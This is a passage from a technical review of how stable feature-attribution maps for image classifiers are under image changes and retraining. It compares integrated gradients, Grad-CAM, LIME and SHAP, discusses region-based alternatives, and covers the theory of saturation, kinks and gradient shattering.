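Photographs also change without an attacker, such as when a camera tilts, the exposure varies, or software compresses the file. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, measured how attribution maps respond to five such changes: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel sideways shift, a 50% increase in brightness, random noise, and JPEG compression at quality 40.

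The tests compared the maps of the original and altered images only if the network gave both the same top class. They covered about 70,000 images from ImageNet, COCO and CIFAR-10, and four networks: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The attribution methods were integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and GradientSHAP, which is related to integrated gradients but uses random sampling. The tests did not include plain gradient saliency.

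The overall stability score is the average of three measures. One is structural similarity, which compares the local patterns in two maps as if they were pictures. Another is Spearman's rank correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The third is the Jaccard overlap $J$ of the two top-100 sets, meaning the number of shared members divided by the number that appear in either set. If the sets share $m$ members, then

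$$J = \frac{m}{200 - m}, \qquad m = \frac{200J}{1+J}$$

so the score of 0.06 for integrated gradients on ImageNet means that about 11 of the 100 stayed. The table makes this conversion for every method and returns the rank correlations to their usual scale of −1 to 1.

| Method | Overall score, ImageNet | Rank correlation, ImageNet | Top 100 kept, ImageNet | Top 100 kept, CIFAR-10 | Top 100 kept, COCO |
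|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.93 | 48 | 59 | 49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.46 | 0.21 | 11 | 22 | 10 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.43 | 0.14 | 7 | 14 | 6 |
| LIME | 0.33 | 0.16 | 13 | 23 | 12 |

On all three datasets, the overall scores rank the methods in the same order: Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, LIME. But for the top 100 alone, LIME is slightly ahead of integrated gradients on every dataset. The rank correlations are also lower than they first appear. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar call a value of about 0.60 for integrated gradients moderate, but two unrelated maps would score 0.5 on their rescaled measure.

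Each set contains 100 of the 150,528 values, three for each pixel, so two unrelated sets would share less than one member on average. Keeping 11 is far better than chance, but it gives little support for reading off individual pixels.

Grad-CAM did much better, but it scores the cells of a grid rather than individual pixels. In the convolutional networks this grid is 7 by 7, so each cell covers 1,024 pixels of the image and can contain the whole top 100. An overlap of 48 mostly indicates that the strongest cell often stays in roughly the same place. LIME divides the image into about 100 patches and gives every pixel in a patch the same score, so its top 100 pixels are usually part of a much larger tie, and which ones are chosen depends on how the software breaks ties. Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP, the only methods in the test that score pixels individually, kept the fewest of their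 top 100.

Some of the measured instability arises because the overlap measure compares fixed positions, while a good map should move with the image when it rotates or shifts. If the top pixel is on a dog's eye and the dog moves 20 pixels to the right, the top pixel should move too, but the measure counts this as a loss. A rotation of 15 degrees moves a point 50 pixels from the centre by about 13 pixels. Averaged over all methods except LIME, about 18 of the top 100 pixels stayed in the top 100 after rotations and shifts, 30 after changes in brightness or noise, and 33 after compression. The last two figures are the fairer test because nothing in the picture moved, and even then about two thirds of the set changed.

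The changes are also larger than those Ghorbani and colleagues made. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 38 brightness steps, which a person would easily notice. The test therefore shows whether a ranking stays stable under changes that people see but would ignore when naming the object, not under changes too faint to see.

Filtering out changed predictions improves on earlier stability tests, but the reported figures are hard to reconcile. On average, 34.5% of pairs kept their prediction after noise and 30.9% after rotation, compared with about 1% after compression or brightening and 0.1% after a shift. A separate table gives an average of 63.3% for ImageNet. Even taking the highest rate listed for each of the five changes in any setting, the average is only 41%, so the two sets of figures cannot both be right as labelled. This makes it unclear how many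 pairs each result is based on.

The ImageNet scores are probably the most informative, because the networks were trained on ImageNet. For COCO, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar replaced each network's final layer with a new one for 80 classes and did not fine-tune on the dataset. The class scores there may therefore be close to arbitrary, which would leave little for an attribution map to explain faithfully.

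### Newer networks and other measures of stability

The instability also appears in networks newer than those of 2017. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tested six methods on six networks, including MobileNetV4 and the vision transformers EVA-02 and DeiT3. They made 50 small random changes to each of 100 ImageNet photographs and recorded the largest distance between the original map and a new one. Integrated gradients had the largest distance on every network, 5 to 17 times that of SmoothGrad.

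This result does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding that integrated gradients held up best, because the two findings compare it with different methods and use different measures. The distance between two maps depends on the size of their scores. If one method's scores are a thousand times smaller than another's, its maps will move a thousand times less, even if both methods change their top pixel every time.

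Myana and colleagues propose a version of integrated gradients that gives all pixels nearly equal weight at each step along the path unless some derivatives clearly stand out. On ResNet101, its maps changed about 8,000 times less than those of integrated gradients, but the advantage was about 28-fold on a relative measure, which divides the change in the map by the map's size and the change in the image by the image's size. By that measure, SmoothGrad was less stable than integrated gradients on this network, scoring 102 against 30 (lower is better). Neither measure shows whether the order of the pixels changed.

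In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from a similar measure. They built a detector for AI-generated photographs in online shop reviews and added noise of 0.03, or about 8 brightness steps, to 184 images. They write that this "reorders pixel importance almost arbitrarily" for integrated gradients and two methods related to Grad-CAM. But the figures behind this claim measure how much the map changed, so they support it only indirectly.

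Attention rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights across its layers, was the most stable method in the same study. Its rank correlation in a separate stability test was above 0.99, so rankings are not always fragile. But like Grad-CAM, it ranks the cells of a coarse grid rather than single pixels.

### Studies of very small sets

Evidence about the top pixel is scarce because most studies examine much larger sets of pixels. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), which compares the maps of equally accurate models, uses the top 5% of features as its smallest set. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that would be about 2,500 pixels. *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (Gu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) is an exception, because it varies the size of the set, k, from 1 to 50.

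| Study | Smallest set | Share of all positions or values |
|---|---|---|
| *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* | Top 5% | 5% |
| Ghorbani and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 100 of 1,024 | 10% |
| Ghorbani and colleagues, ImageNet | 1,000 of about 50,000 | 2% |
| Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar | 100 of 150,528 | 0.07% |
| Gu and colleagues | 1 of 576 | 0.17% |

The share of images whose top pixel kept first place would settle the matter, but none of these studies reports it. Gu and colleagues include k = 1 but do not report it separately. Ghorbani and colleagues report a top-5 result, but for training images rather than pixels. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affected a prediction, on a network that tells roses from sunflowers. At a limit of 8, a designed change left on average only two of the five most influential training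 images in the top five.

Gu and colleagues developed an algorithm to find how small a change must be to guarantee that the top-k set stays the same. For a given limit on the size of the change, the algorithm calculates the lowest and highest score that each position in the map could reach. If the lowest score inside the top-k set is at least as high as the highest score outside it, no change within the limit can alter the set. The algorithm then searches for the largest limit that passes this test.

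They applied it to class activation maps of traffic signs, made with a small network whose maps have 24 by 24 positions. For one "no entry" sign and k = 15, the guaranteed limit was 0.0009 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, about a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. A search like that of Ghorbani and colleagues displaced one of the 15 positions at a limit of 0.002, and all but three at 0.07, or about 18 brightness steps.

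The guarantee is conservative. For the two kinds of sign Gu and colleagues studied most closely, the smallest change that actually disrupted the set was typically about five times larger than the guaranteed limit. Calculating the guarantee took about a minute per image, even for this small network, and they say the method does not yet scale to the networks used in self-driving cars.

Gu and colleagues' most useful result for the top pixel concerns the gap between the lowest score inside the top-k set and the highest score outside it. For k = 1, this gap is the top pixel's lead over the second-place pixel. Across the values of k they tried, a wider gap went with a larger guaranteed limit, and the search also needed a larger change to upset the set. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) derives a related guarantee for a modified SmoothGrad, in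 which large gaps between certain ranks ensure a minimum overlap with high probability. However, the 50 noisy copies usually recommended are too few to make that guarantee useful.

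## The case for reading regions instead of single pixels

If a map's highest scores are isolated dots and every dot moves one pixel to the right, the top-k intersection falls to zero, although a viewer would see almost no difference. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that such a strict metric makes attribution maps look more fragile than they are, so much so that random noise looks like a strong attack. In their view, a map can still show which part of the image mattered even when the ranking of its pixels changes.

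### Counting near misses

Let $S$ be the top-k set of the original map and $T$ the top-k set after some change to the image. Let $N_w(S)$ be all the positions within $w$ pixels of a member of $S$ in any direction, so that each member has a square window $2w+1$ pixels wide. Kamath and colleagues define two measures:

$$\text{precision}_w = \frac{|S \cap N_w(T)|}{k}, \qquad \text{recall}_w = \frac{|T \cap N_w(S)|}{k}$$

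Precision is the share of old top pixels that have a new one nearby, and recall is the share of new top pixels that have an old one nearby. With $w = 0$, both equal the ordinary top-k intersection. In this grid of 6 by 6 pixels, O marks the old top three and N the new top three:

```
.  .  .  .  .  .
.  O  N  O  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .
N  N  .  .  O  .
.  .  .  .  .  .
```

The sets share no pixels, so the top-3 intersection is 0. With 3-by-3 pixel windows, the N in the second row is next to two of the three old pixels, so precision is 2/3. The other two new pixels have no old pixel next to them, so recall is 1/3.

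In one photograph of a flower, a designed change of the kind Ghorbani and colleagues introduced left only 14% of the top 1,000 pixels in place in the integrated gradients map. Counting nearby pixels as matches raised this to 25% with windows of 3 by 3 pixels and 40% with windows of 5 by 5. Counting nearby pixels made a larger difference for gradient saliency when Kamath and colleagues randomly raised or lowered the values in about 500 ImageNet photographs and compared the maps of a normally trained ResNet50. Only 38% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in place, but 79% of the new ones lay within three pixels of an old one. It helped less for layer-wise relevance propagation, where the share rose only from 10% to 25% and most of the new top pixels were more than three pixels from any old one.

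Allowing for small shifts in position also helps much less when someone deliberately tries to change the map. On SqueezeNet with integrated gradients, a search that targeted the top 1,000 pixels left 5% of them in place, and recall was only 28% even with windows of 7 by 7 pixels.

### Spreading the top pixels out

Kamath and colleagues see a second cause of fragility in the way top pixels crowd together. If an image has several important parts but the highest scores all lie in one of them, a small change can displace the whole set at once. They therefore select the top pixels differently:

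1. Take the pixel with the highest score.
2. Rule out every other pixel in the window around it.
3. Take the highest-scoring pixel that remains, and repeat until there are k.

They state that the result has the highest total score of any k pixels spaced this far apart, but this is not always true. For four pixels in a row with scores of 3, 4, 3 and 0, a window of three pixels and k = 2, the procedure takes the 4 and then the 0, for a total of 4, while the two 3s would add up to 6. The procedure also always picks the ordinary top pixel first, so it doesn't make first place more secure.

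The table shows results, in percent, for random noise on the normally trained ResNet50. "Near" is recall with windows of 7 by 7 pixels.

| Method | Top 1,000, exact | Top 1,000, near | Spread out, exact | Spread out, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 38 | 79 | 31 | 83 |
| Gradient times input | 33 | 78 | 29 | 87 |
| DeepLIFT | 29 | 76 | 25 | 85 |
| Integrated gradients | 26 | 71 | 24 | 84 |
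| GradientSHAP | 23 | 65 | 19 | 81 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 10 | 25 | 10 | 75 |

Spreading the pixels out slightly lowers the exact agreement for most methods. The high figures in the last column appear only when spreading and tolerance are combined.

### How much of the agreement is chance

Kamath and colleagues prove that widening the windows never lowers precision or recall, so a rise in either is not by itself evidence of stability. In the small grid above, 7-by-7-pixel windows would raise both measures to 1, because the windows around the three old pixels would cover 35 of the 36 positions. Even the 3-by-3 windows cover 24. A new pixel placed at random would therefore count as a near miss two times in three, and the recall of 1/3 is worse than chance.

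The same calculation works for a photograph, where the recall expected from an unrelated map is roughly the share of the image that the windows cover. A 7 by 7 window has 49 positions, so 1,000 windows cover at most 49,000. That is 95% of a 227 by 227 image, the size Kamath and colleagues give for ImageNet, and 98% of a 224 by 224 image. If the pixels are as close together as the spacing rule allows, their windows cover about a third of the image. Placing 1,000 pixels at random with no spacing rule would cover about 61%, and spacing them out would raise this because the windows would overlap less.

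Kamath and colleagues report no score for unrelated maps, but their results suggest that such maps would also score high on spread-out recall. On SqueezeNet, the exact agreement for integrated gradients ranged from 5% under the top-k search to 31% under random noise, while the spread-out recall stayed between 72% and 87%. For layer-wise relevance propagation, spreading out the pixels raised recall from 25% to 75%, although the exact agreement stayed at 10%. A measure that gives 75% to a map whose top pixels have mostly moved is probably measuring coverage.

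Some of the agreement is real, however. Images in the flower dataset have 128 by 128 pixels, or 16,384 positions, so 1,000 windows of 3 by 3 can cover at most 55% of them. Spread-out recall with these windows was 87% for the flower photograph, well above that limit. Kamath and colleagues report 95% for the same photograph with 5 by 5 windows, but that figure is less informative because 1,000 such windows contain 25,000 positions in total and could cover the whole image.

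The 79% result for gradient saliency without spreading also looks better than chance. The old top pixels' windows would cover about 3% of the image if those pixels formed one solid block, and only 61% even if they were scattered at random. Noise therefore seems to leave many of the new top pixels close to old ones.

Correcting for chance can reverse a conclusion. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) makes this correction when testing whether maps for networks that take DNA sequences as input highlight the short sequence to which a protein binds. The overlap expected by chance differed up to 3.6-fold among 268 proteins because these short sequences vary in length. After correction, one protein that had counted as a failure had the second-highest score.

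### What people see in the maps

Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare maps. Each question showed a photograph of a flower and two integrated gradients maps, typically one of the original image and one of an altered copy, without revealing which was which. Participants could answer that both maps explained the image well and were similar, that both explained it well but were dissimilar, that only one explained it well, or that neither did. In the main result, 70% of responses agreed with the tolerant measure and 30% with top-k intersection. For a pair in which the alteration was random noise, 94% agreed with the tolerant measure.

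The way they sorted the answers weakens this result. Only a preference for the original map counted in favour of top-k intersection. The tolerant measure was credited with responses from people who found the maps dissimilar but equally good and from people who preferred the altered map, although both groups had noticed a difference. For one pair of maps, more than half of the responses credited to the tolerant measure came from people who preferred the altered map. The survey was probably also small, since the exact figures, 70.37% and 29.63%, would fit 19 and 8 responses out of 27. People who can judge whether two maps look alike still can't judge whether either one reflects what the network used.

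Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, accept that the usual tests are unfair to attribution methods but change a different part of them. They still compare maps directly, but they count two images as similar only if the images are close together and the network gives them nearly the same class score. A second network, trained separately for each photograph, generates these images. This answers the worry that a map changed because the network responded differently to the altered image. However, they measure the average distance between maps, which does not show whether the top pixel stays the same.

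### What this defence concedes

Defending attribution maps this way means giving up the claim that they can identify a single most important pixel. The tolerant measures count a pixel as stable when a nearby pixel has replaced it in the top-k set, and they ignore the order within that set. A high score therefore supports a statement such as "the network responded to this part of the petal", but not "the network responded most to this pixel".

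The same idea could still usefully test the top pixel's location. With k = 1 and windows of 7 by 7 pixels, the test would check whether the new top pixel lands within three pixels of the old one. A randomly placed pixel would pass about once in a thousand attempts, so chance would have little effect on the result. Chance has a much larger effect in the main results of Kamath and colleagues, which use sets of 100 or 1,000 pixels.

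### Ranking blocks

A more direct way to read regions is to divide the image into blocks and rank the blocks by their average score. In a block of 8 by 8 pixels, that is an average of 64 scores. If the errors in these scores were independent, the error in the average would typically be one eighth as large as the error in a single score. The reduction is smaller when neighbouring pixels have similar errors.

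Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, rank blocks for this reason. Their method, OSCAR, looks for shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. In one experiment, they trained a network to recognise blond hair on photographs in which almost all the blond people were women and almost all the others were men. Such a network can do well by recognising gender. OSCAR tests for this in four steps:

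1. Train two more networks, one on the same task with more balanced data and one to predict gender.
2. For every test image and each of the three networks, compute an attribution map, average the scores in each block and rank the blocks.
3. Take each block's median rank over all the test images, which gives one ranking per network.
4. Correlate the suspect network's ranking with the gender network's, after removing what the balanced network's ranking can account for.

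With ResNet50, the correlation for the hair task was 0.96 or 0.97, whether the image was divided into 8-pixel blocks, 16-pixel blocks or irregular patches. Across faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, the correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97, and changing how the image was divided shifted the correlation by at most 0.04 for any one network and dataset. When Achara and colleagues retrained all three networks from different random starting points, the correlations for the hair task stayed much the same.

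A correlation of 0.96 means that two networks trained for different tasks relied on similar blocks. These figures do not measure how stable a block ranking is. The result that survived retraining summarizes the whole ranking over 1,000 test images, so the top block on a single photograph could still change with each retraining. The method also needs aligned images, such as cropped faces, because otherwise the same block would show an eye in one image and a wall in the next.

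The main experiments are also a weak test of whether blocks remove pixel noise, because they use Grad-CAM. Its cells in ResNet50 are 32 pixels wide, larger than the blocks, so there is little pixel noise to average away. Achara and colleagues report similar stability for layer-wise relevance propagation, which scores individual pixels, and this result is better evidence for their explanation.

Stronger evidence that the block scores are faithful comes from Achara and colleagues, who used the scores to turn down the regions associated with gender inside the trained hair network and turn up those associated with the task. ResNet50's accuracy on the group it handled worst rose from 21% to 75%. When they moved the same scores to the wrong places, accuracy stayed at 21% on average. The gains were much smaller on chest X-rays, where one of the two networks did slightly worse.

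*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) also uses retraining to compare single items directly with groups, in networks that plan vehicle routes. It compares gradient attributions from four training runs of each network. The highest-ranked location on the route was the same in about half of the pairs of runs. The highest-ranked group of features was the same in 95% to 99% of pairs for one design, but in only about 63% for some others. The runs presumably agreed more often on groups partly because there are fewer groups than locations. The result suggests that grouping usually makes the top rank more stable across runs, but doesn't guarantee that it stays the same.

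### Ranking patches that follow the image

Square blocks can cut an object in half. Superpixels do this less because they group neighbouring pixels of similar colour, so their borders tend to follow the edges in the image. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) offers them as an alternative because explanations made of individual pixels can be scattered fragments.

Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, in *SWAG*, divide an image into about 300 superpixels and give each one the average of its pixel scores:

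$$E_i = \frac{1}{|R_i|}\sum_{p \in R_i} M_p$$

Here $R_i$ is the set of pixels in patch $i$, and $M_p$ is the score of pixel $p$, which they calculate with guided backpropagation. They also tried drawing the patches around areas of similar attribution score instead of similar colour.

Averaging loses fine detail. In the deletion test on ImageNet with ResNet50, where lower is better, the average class probability was 0.074 for the original pixel map, 0.095 for patches based on the scores, 0.119 for ordinary superpixels and 0.142 for Grad-CAM. Patches did better than the pixel map when Hartley and colleagues removed the highest-ranked parts of the images and then retrained the network. On photographs of birds, the average accuracy after retraining was 0.173 for superpixels and 0.231 for the pixel map (lower is again better). The pixel map seems to show the exact points on which one trained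 network depends, while removing patches takes away more of the information that any network could use.

Averaging also does not repair a poor map. When Hartley and colleagues filled the superpixels with plain gradients instead of guided backpropagation, the deletion score on ResNet50 was 0.190, compared with 0.188 for a simple edge detector that uses no information from the network.

Averaging over a block can hide a small detail. If one pixel in a block of 64 scores 1 and the rest score 0, the block averages 0.016 and ranks below a block in which every pixel scores 0.02. The image's top pixel can therefore lie in a low-ranked block. Smaller patches reduce this problem but bring back the noise, and someone has to choose the size. Hartley and colleagues found that using more superpixels improved the deletion score, but the maps became worse at locating objects beyond 200 to 300 superpixels.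 Achara and colleagues recommend reporting results for both coarse and fine divisions.

The exact method of drawing the patches does not always matter. *From Pixels to Perception* (2025), which trains a network to choose the superpixels it needs, found little difference between two common superpixel algorithms when both produced a similar number of patches.

The choice of regions greatly affected the stability of LIME's rankings on scanned documents. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) ran LIME repeatedly on the same invoices, budgets and forms and compared the rankings of the patches. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.975 for a grid of 4 by 4 blocks, 0.792 and 0.432 for two kinds of superpixel, and 0.933 for boxes drawn around the text. When they added ever finer grids to the text boxes, the correlation fell to 0.615. The text boxes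 were less stable than the 4 by 4 grid but more faithful, doing better on both the deletion and insertion tests.

Many of these documents carry a small code that identifies their type, and networks learn to read it. In 15 of 60 documents, Telnoff and colleagues found that the code ranked first when LIME used text boxes. With superpixels, the code was among the top five patches in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39, because the patches merged it with the blank paper around it.

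## Whether the instability comes from the gradient or from the network

Averaging scores over blocks or patches can make a ranking more stable, but it does not explain why pixel scores change so easily. The gradient may be a poor measure of how much a pixel matters, or the network may actually depend on different pixels in two nearly identical images. A better attribution method could fix the first problem but not the second, because any faithful map would reflect the network's instability.

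### Saturation

One failure of gradient saliency involves no instability at all. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so gradient saliency gives the input a score of zero, although the whole output depends on it. Integrated gradients with a reference value of 0 gives the input a score of 1. The derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so it averages 0.5, which is then multiplied by the change in $x$, which is 2.

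Saturation can make gradient saliency rank the wrong pixel first. Suppose the class score is $S = f(x_1) + 0.1\,x_2$, where $f$ is flat around 2, and both pixels have the value 2. Gradient saliency gives pixel 1 a score of 0 and pixel 2 a score of 0.1, so pixel 2 ranks first. Yet setting pixel 1 to zero would lower the class score by 1, while setting pixel 2 to zero would lower it by only 0.2. A stability test would not reveal the problem, because small changes to the image leave the gradient ranking the same. The error comes from the gradient, since the network's output is steady and clearly depends more on pixel 1.

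The final softmax step causes saturation as well, as Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) show in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*. If $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$, the gradient of the probability of class $c$ is

$$\nabla p_c = p_c\Big(\nabla S_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla S_j\Big)$$

When the network is almost certain of class $c$, the sum nearly equals $\nabla S_c$, so the bracket is close to zero. This is another reason to compute the gradient from the score before the softmax.

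Saturation still partly affects integrated gradients, because the method's path also runs through the flat region and any small derivatives there add to the total. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) examines how these derivatives affect the total.

### Kinks

A ReLU also creates a kink, a point where the slope changes abruptly. Consider two pixels with values $a$ and $b$ and the class score

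$$S = \max(2a + b,\; a + 2b)$$

A network can compute this with a single ReLU, as $a + 2b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$. The kink lies where the two pixels are equally bright. At (0.51, 0.50) the first expression is larger, so the score is 1.52 and the gradient is (2, 1). Darkening pixel $a$ by 0.02, or about five brightness steps, makes the second expression larger. The score falls only to 1.49, but the gradient becomes (1, 2).

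| Method | Scores of $a$ and $b$ at (0.51, 0.50) | Scores of $a$ and $b$ at (0.49, 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Integrated gradients from black | 1.02 and 0.50 | 0.49 and 1.00 |
| Occlusion with black | 0.52 and 0.50 | 0.49 and 0.51 |
| Exact SHAP with black | 0.77 and 0.75 | 0.735 and 0.755 |

The top pixel changes in every row. However, occlusion and SHAP give the two pixels nearly equal scores on both sides of the kink, while the other two methods give the top pixel about twice the score of the other. Integrated gradients does no better than the plain gradient here because its path never crosses the kink. The same pixel stays brighter the whole time the image fades in from black.

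A large lead in a gradient map therefore does not guarantee that the top pixel is stable. When the score is the product of two pixel values, as in an earlier example, the gradient scores differ by only 0.01, so a careful reader could see that they are almost tied. Near a kink, the top pixel can be unstable even though the map shows no near-tie.

Real networks have many kinks. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) describes how these kinks divide the possible images into regions. For any image, each ReLU neuron is either on or off, and all images with the same pattern of on and off neurons form one region. Within a region the network is exactly a weighted sum, so every image there has the same gradient map and the same top pixel. Crossing into the next region switches a neuron, which can change the derivatives of many pixels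 at once.

### Shattered gradients

Depth can make these jumps much more frequent. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) computed the derivative of small untrained networks at 256 evenly spaced inputs. Each network had one input, one output and 200 neurons per hidden layer. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, so it was similar at neighbouring inputs. With 24 layers it looked like white noise, with neighbouring values unrelated.

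Their explanation is that the derivative is a sum over all paths through active neurons. Random starting weights make the contributions of different paths uncorrelated, so the derivatives at two inputs are correlated only to the extent that the inputs share active paths. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half the neurons in every layer, and that two inputs have half of their active neurons in common. Across $L$ layers, the correlation is then

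$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^L$$

For 24 layers, the correlation is about one in 17 million. Residual networks, which add shortcuts around their layers, lose correlation much more slowly. With batch normalisation (a standard rescaling step), their correlation falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$. For a residual network of 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the designer scales each layer's contribution down to a tenth.

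These figures do not apply directly to attribution maps. Two copies of a photograph that differ only by faint noise share far more than half of their active neurons. If they shared 99% in every layer, the same reasoning would give a correlation of $0.99^{24}$, or 0.79. The analysis is also of untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. It explains why deeper networks might have more erratic maps, but does not measure how erratic the maps are after training.

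### The curvature argument

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the fragility of gradient maps by the curvature of the class score. If $\delta$ is a small change to the image, then

$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is how fast the derivative for pixel $i$ changes as pixel $j$ changes. For a weighted sum, every entry is zero, so the map never changes.

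The simplest model with some curvature is a single unit, $S = g(w \cdot x)$, which puts a weighted sum through a curved function $g$. Its gradient is $g'(w \cdot x)\,w$, and the relative change in the score of any pixel is about

$$\frac{g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}\; w \cdot \delta$$

An attacker who may change each value by at most $\varepsilon$ can make $w \cdot \delta$ as large as $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$ by moving every value in the direction of its weight's sign. If all $d$ weights have the same magnitude and their squares add up to 1, $\sum_i |w_i|$ is $\sqrt{d}$. That is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph with 3,072 values and 388 for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528. This is why Ghorbani and colleagues expected networks with more inputs to be more fragile.

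But the relative change contains no $i$, so it is the same for every pixel. All the scores grow or shrink by the same factor, and their order stays the same. Ghorbani and colleagues also divide each map by its sum before comparing maps, so in this model their normalised map would not change at all. The one-unit model shows how the overall strength of a gradient can change, but it cannot explain the reshuffled rankings in their experiments. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) derives a limit on how much a gradient map can change, but it also assumes a single unit, so its derivation cannot explain the reshuffling either.

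Reordering needs at least two units whose weights point in different directions. With two units, the gradient is

$$\nabla S = v_1\, g'(w_1 \cdot x)\, w_1 + v_2\, g'(w_2 \cdot x)\, w_2$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the weights of the units in the final score. If $w_1 = (2, 1)$, $w_2 = (1, 2)$ and $v_1 = v_2 = 1$, pixel $a$ ranks first whenever the slope of the first unit is steeper than that of the second. A small change to the image can alter which slope is steeper.

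A second layer also explains how an attacker can change the map without changing the prediction. In the one-unit model, the change that disturbs the map most also moves the class score most. Ghorbani and colleagues show that with two layers these directions generally differ. They measured the angle between them for 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and describe the directions as orthogonal.

The Hessian formula needs an adjustment for ReLU networks, where the second derivatives are zero within each region and undefined at the kinks. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, treat a kink as a point of unlimited curvature. They round it off by replacing the ReLU with a smooth curve called softplus:

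$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(t) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta t}\big)$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the curve comes to a ReLU. Between two images with the same output, the direction of the gradient provably changes by at most a constant times $\beta$ times the distance between the images along the surface of equal output. That distance can be much longer than the straight line between them, which is one reason images that look the same can have very different maps.

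In the two-pixel example, softplus changes the gradient to

$$(1 + s,\; 2 - s), \qquad s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(a - b)}}$$

At (0.51, 0.50), a $\beta$ of 1,000 still gives scores of almost exactly 2 and 1, while a $\beta$ of 1 gives 1.5025 and 1.4975. Pixel $a$ ranks first in both cases, but the scores at the smaller $\beta$ show how narrow its lead is.

### Networks that differ only in their random start

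Retraining provides another way to look for the source of the instability, because the image stays exactly the same. Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies of the network ResNet18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The copies had different random starting weights and saw the training images in different random orders. They all reached an accuracy between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each photograph, Woerl and colleagues computed the average map $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each pixel's score across the copies. They then compared the overall size of the two:

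$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

A signal-to-noise ratio below 1 means the random differences are larger than what the copies have in common. The table gives the ratios for Imagenette and three network designs.

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad with integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
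| DeepLIFT | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM, middle layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

Across Imagenette and CIFAR-10, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) for the plain gradient was between 0.44 and 0.59. If each map is the common average plus independent noise, the cosine similarity between two copies' maps should be about $\mathrm{SNR}^2/(1 + \mathrm{SNR}^2)$, which is only 0.16 to 0.26 on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated patterns. The LIME and SHAP figures may also include noise from those methods' random sampling.

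When Woerl and colleagues gave all copies the same starting weights, the ratio rose only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the starting weights caused some of the variation, but much of it came from the order of the training images and other random choices. A slower, more conventional training procedure gave a similar ratio of 0.79.

They also trained simple networks on small pictures of clothing, 20 for each combination of design choices. Wider layers raised the ratio, while extra layers lowered it. Adding ReLUs or max-pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small area) lowered it sharply. These results fit the idea that kinks and depth make gradients erratic, but they do not show exactly how.

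If two networks give the same output for every image, their plain gradient maps are also the same, whatever their internal weights. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance. It helps to settle the source of this noise, because two copies with different gradient maps must compute different functions. The same holds for integrated gradients, but not for DeepLIFT or layer-wise relevance propagation, whose maps can differ even when the functions are identical.

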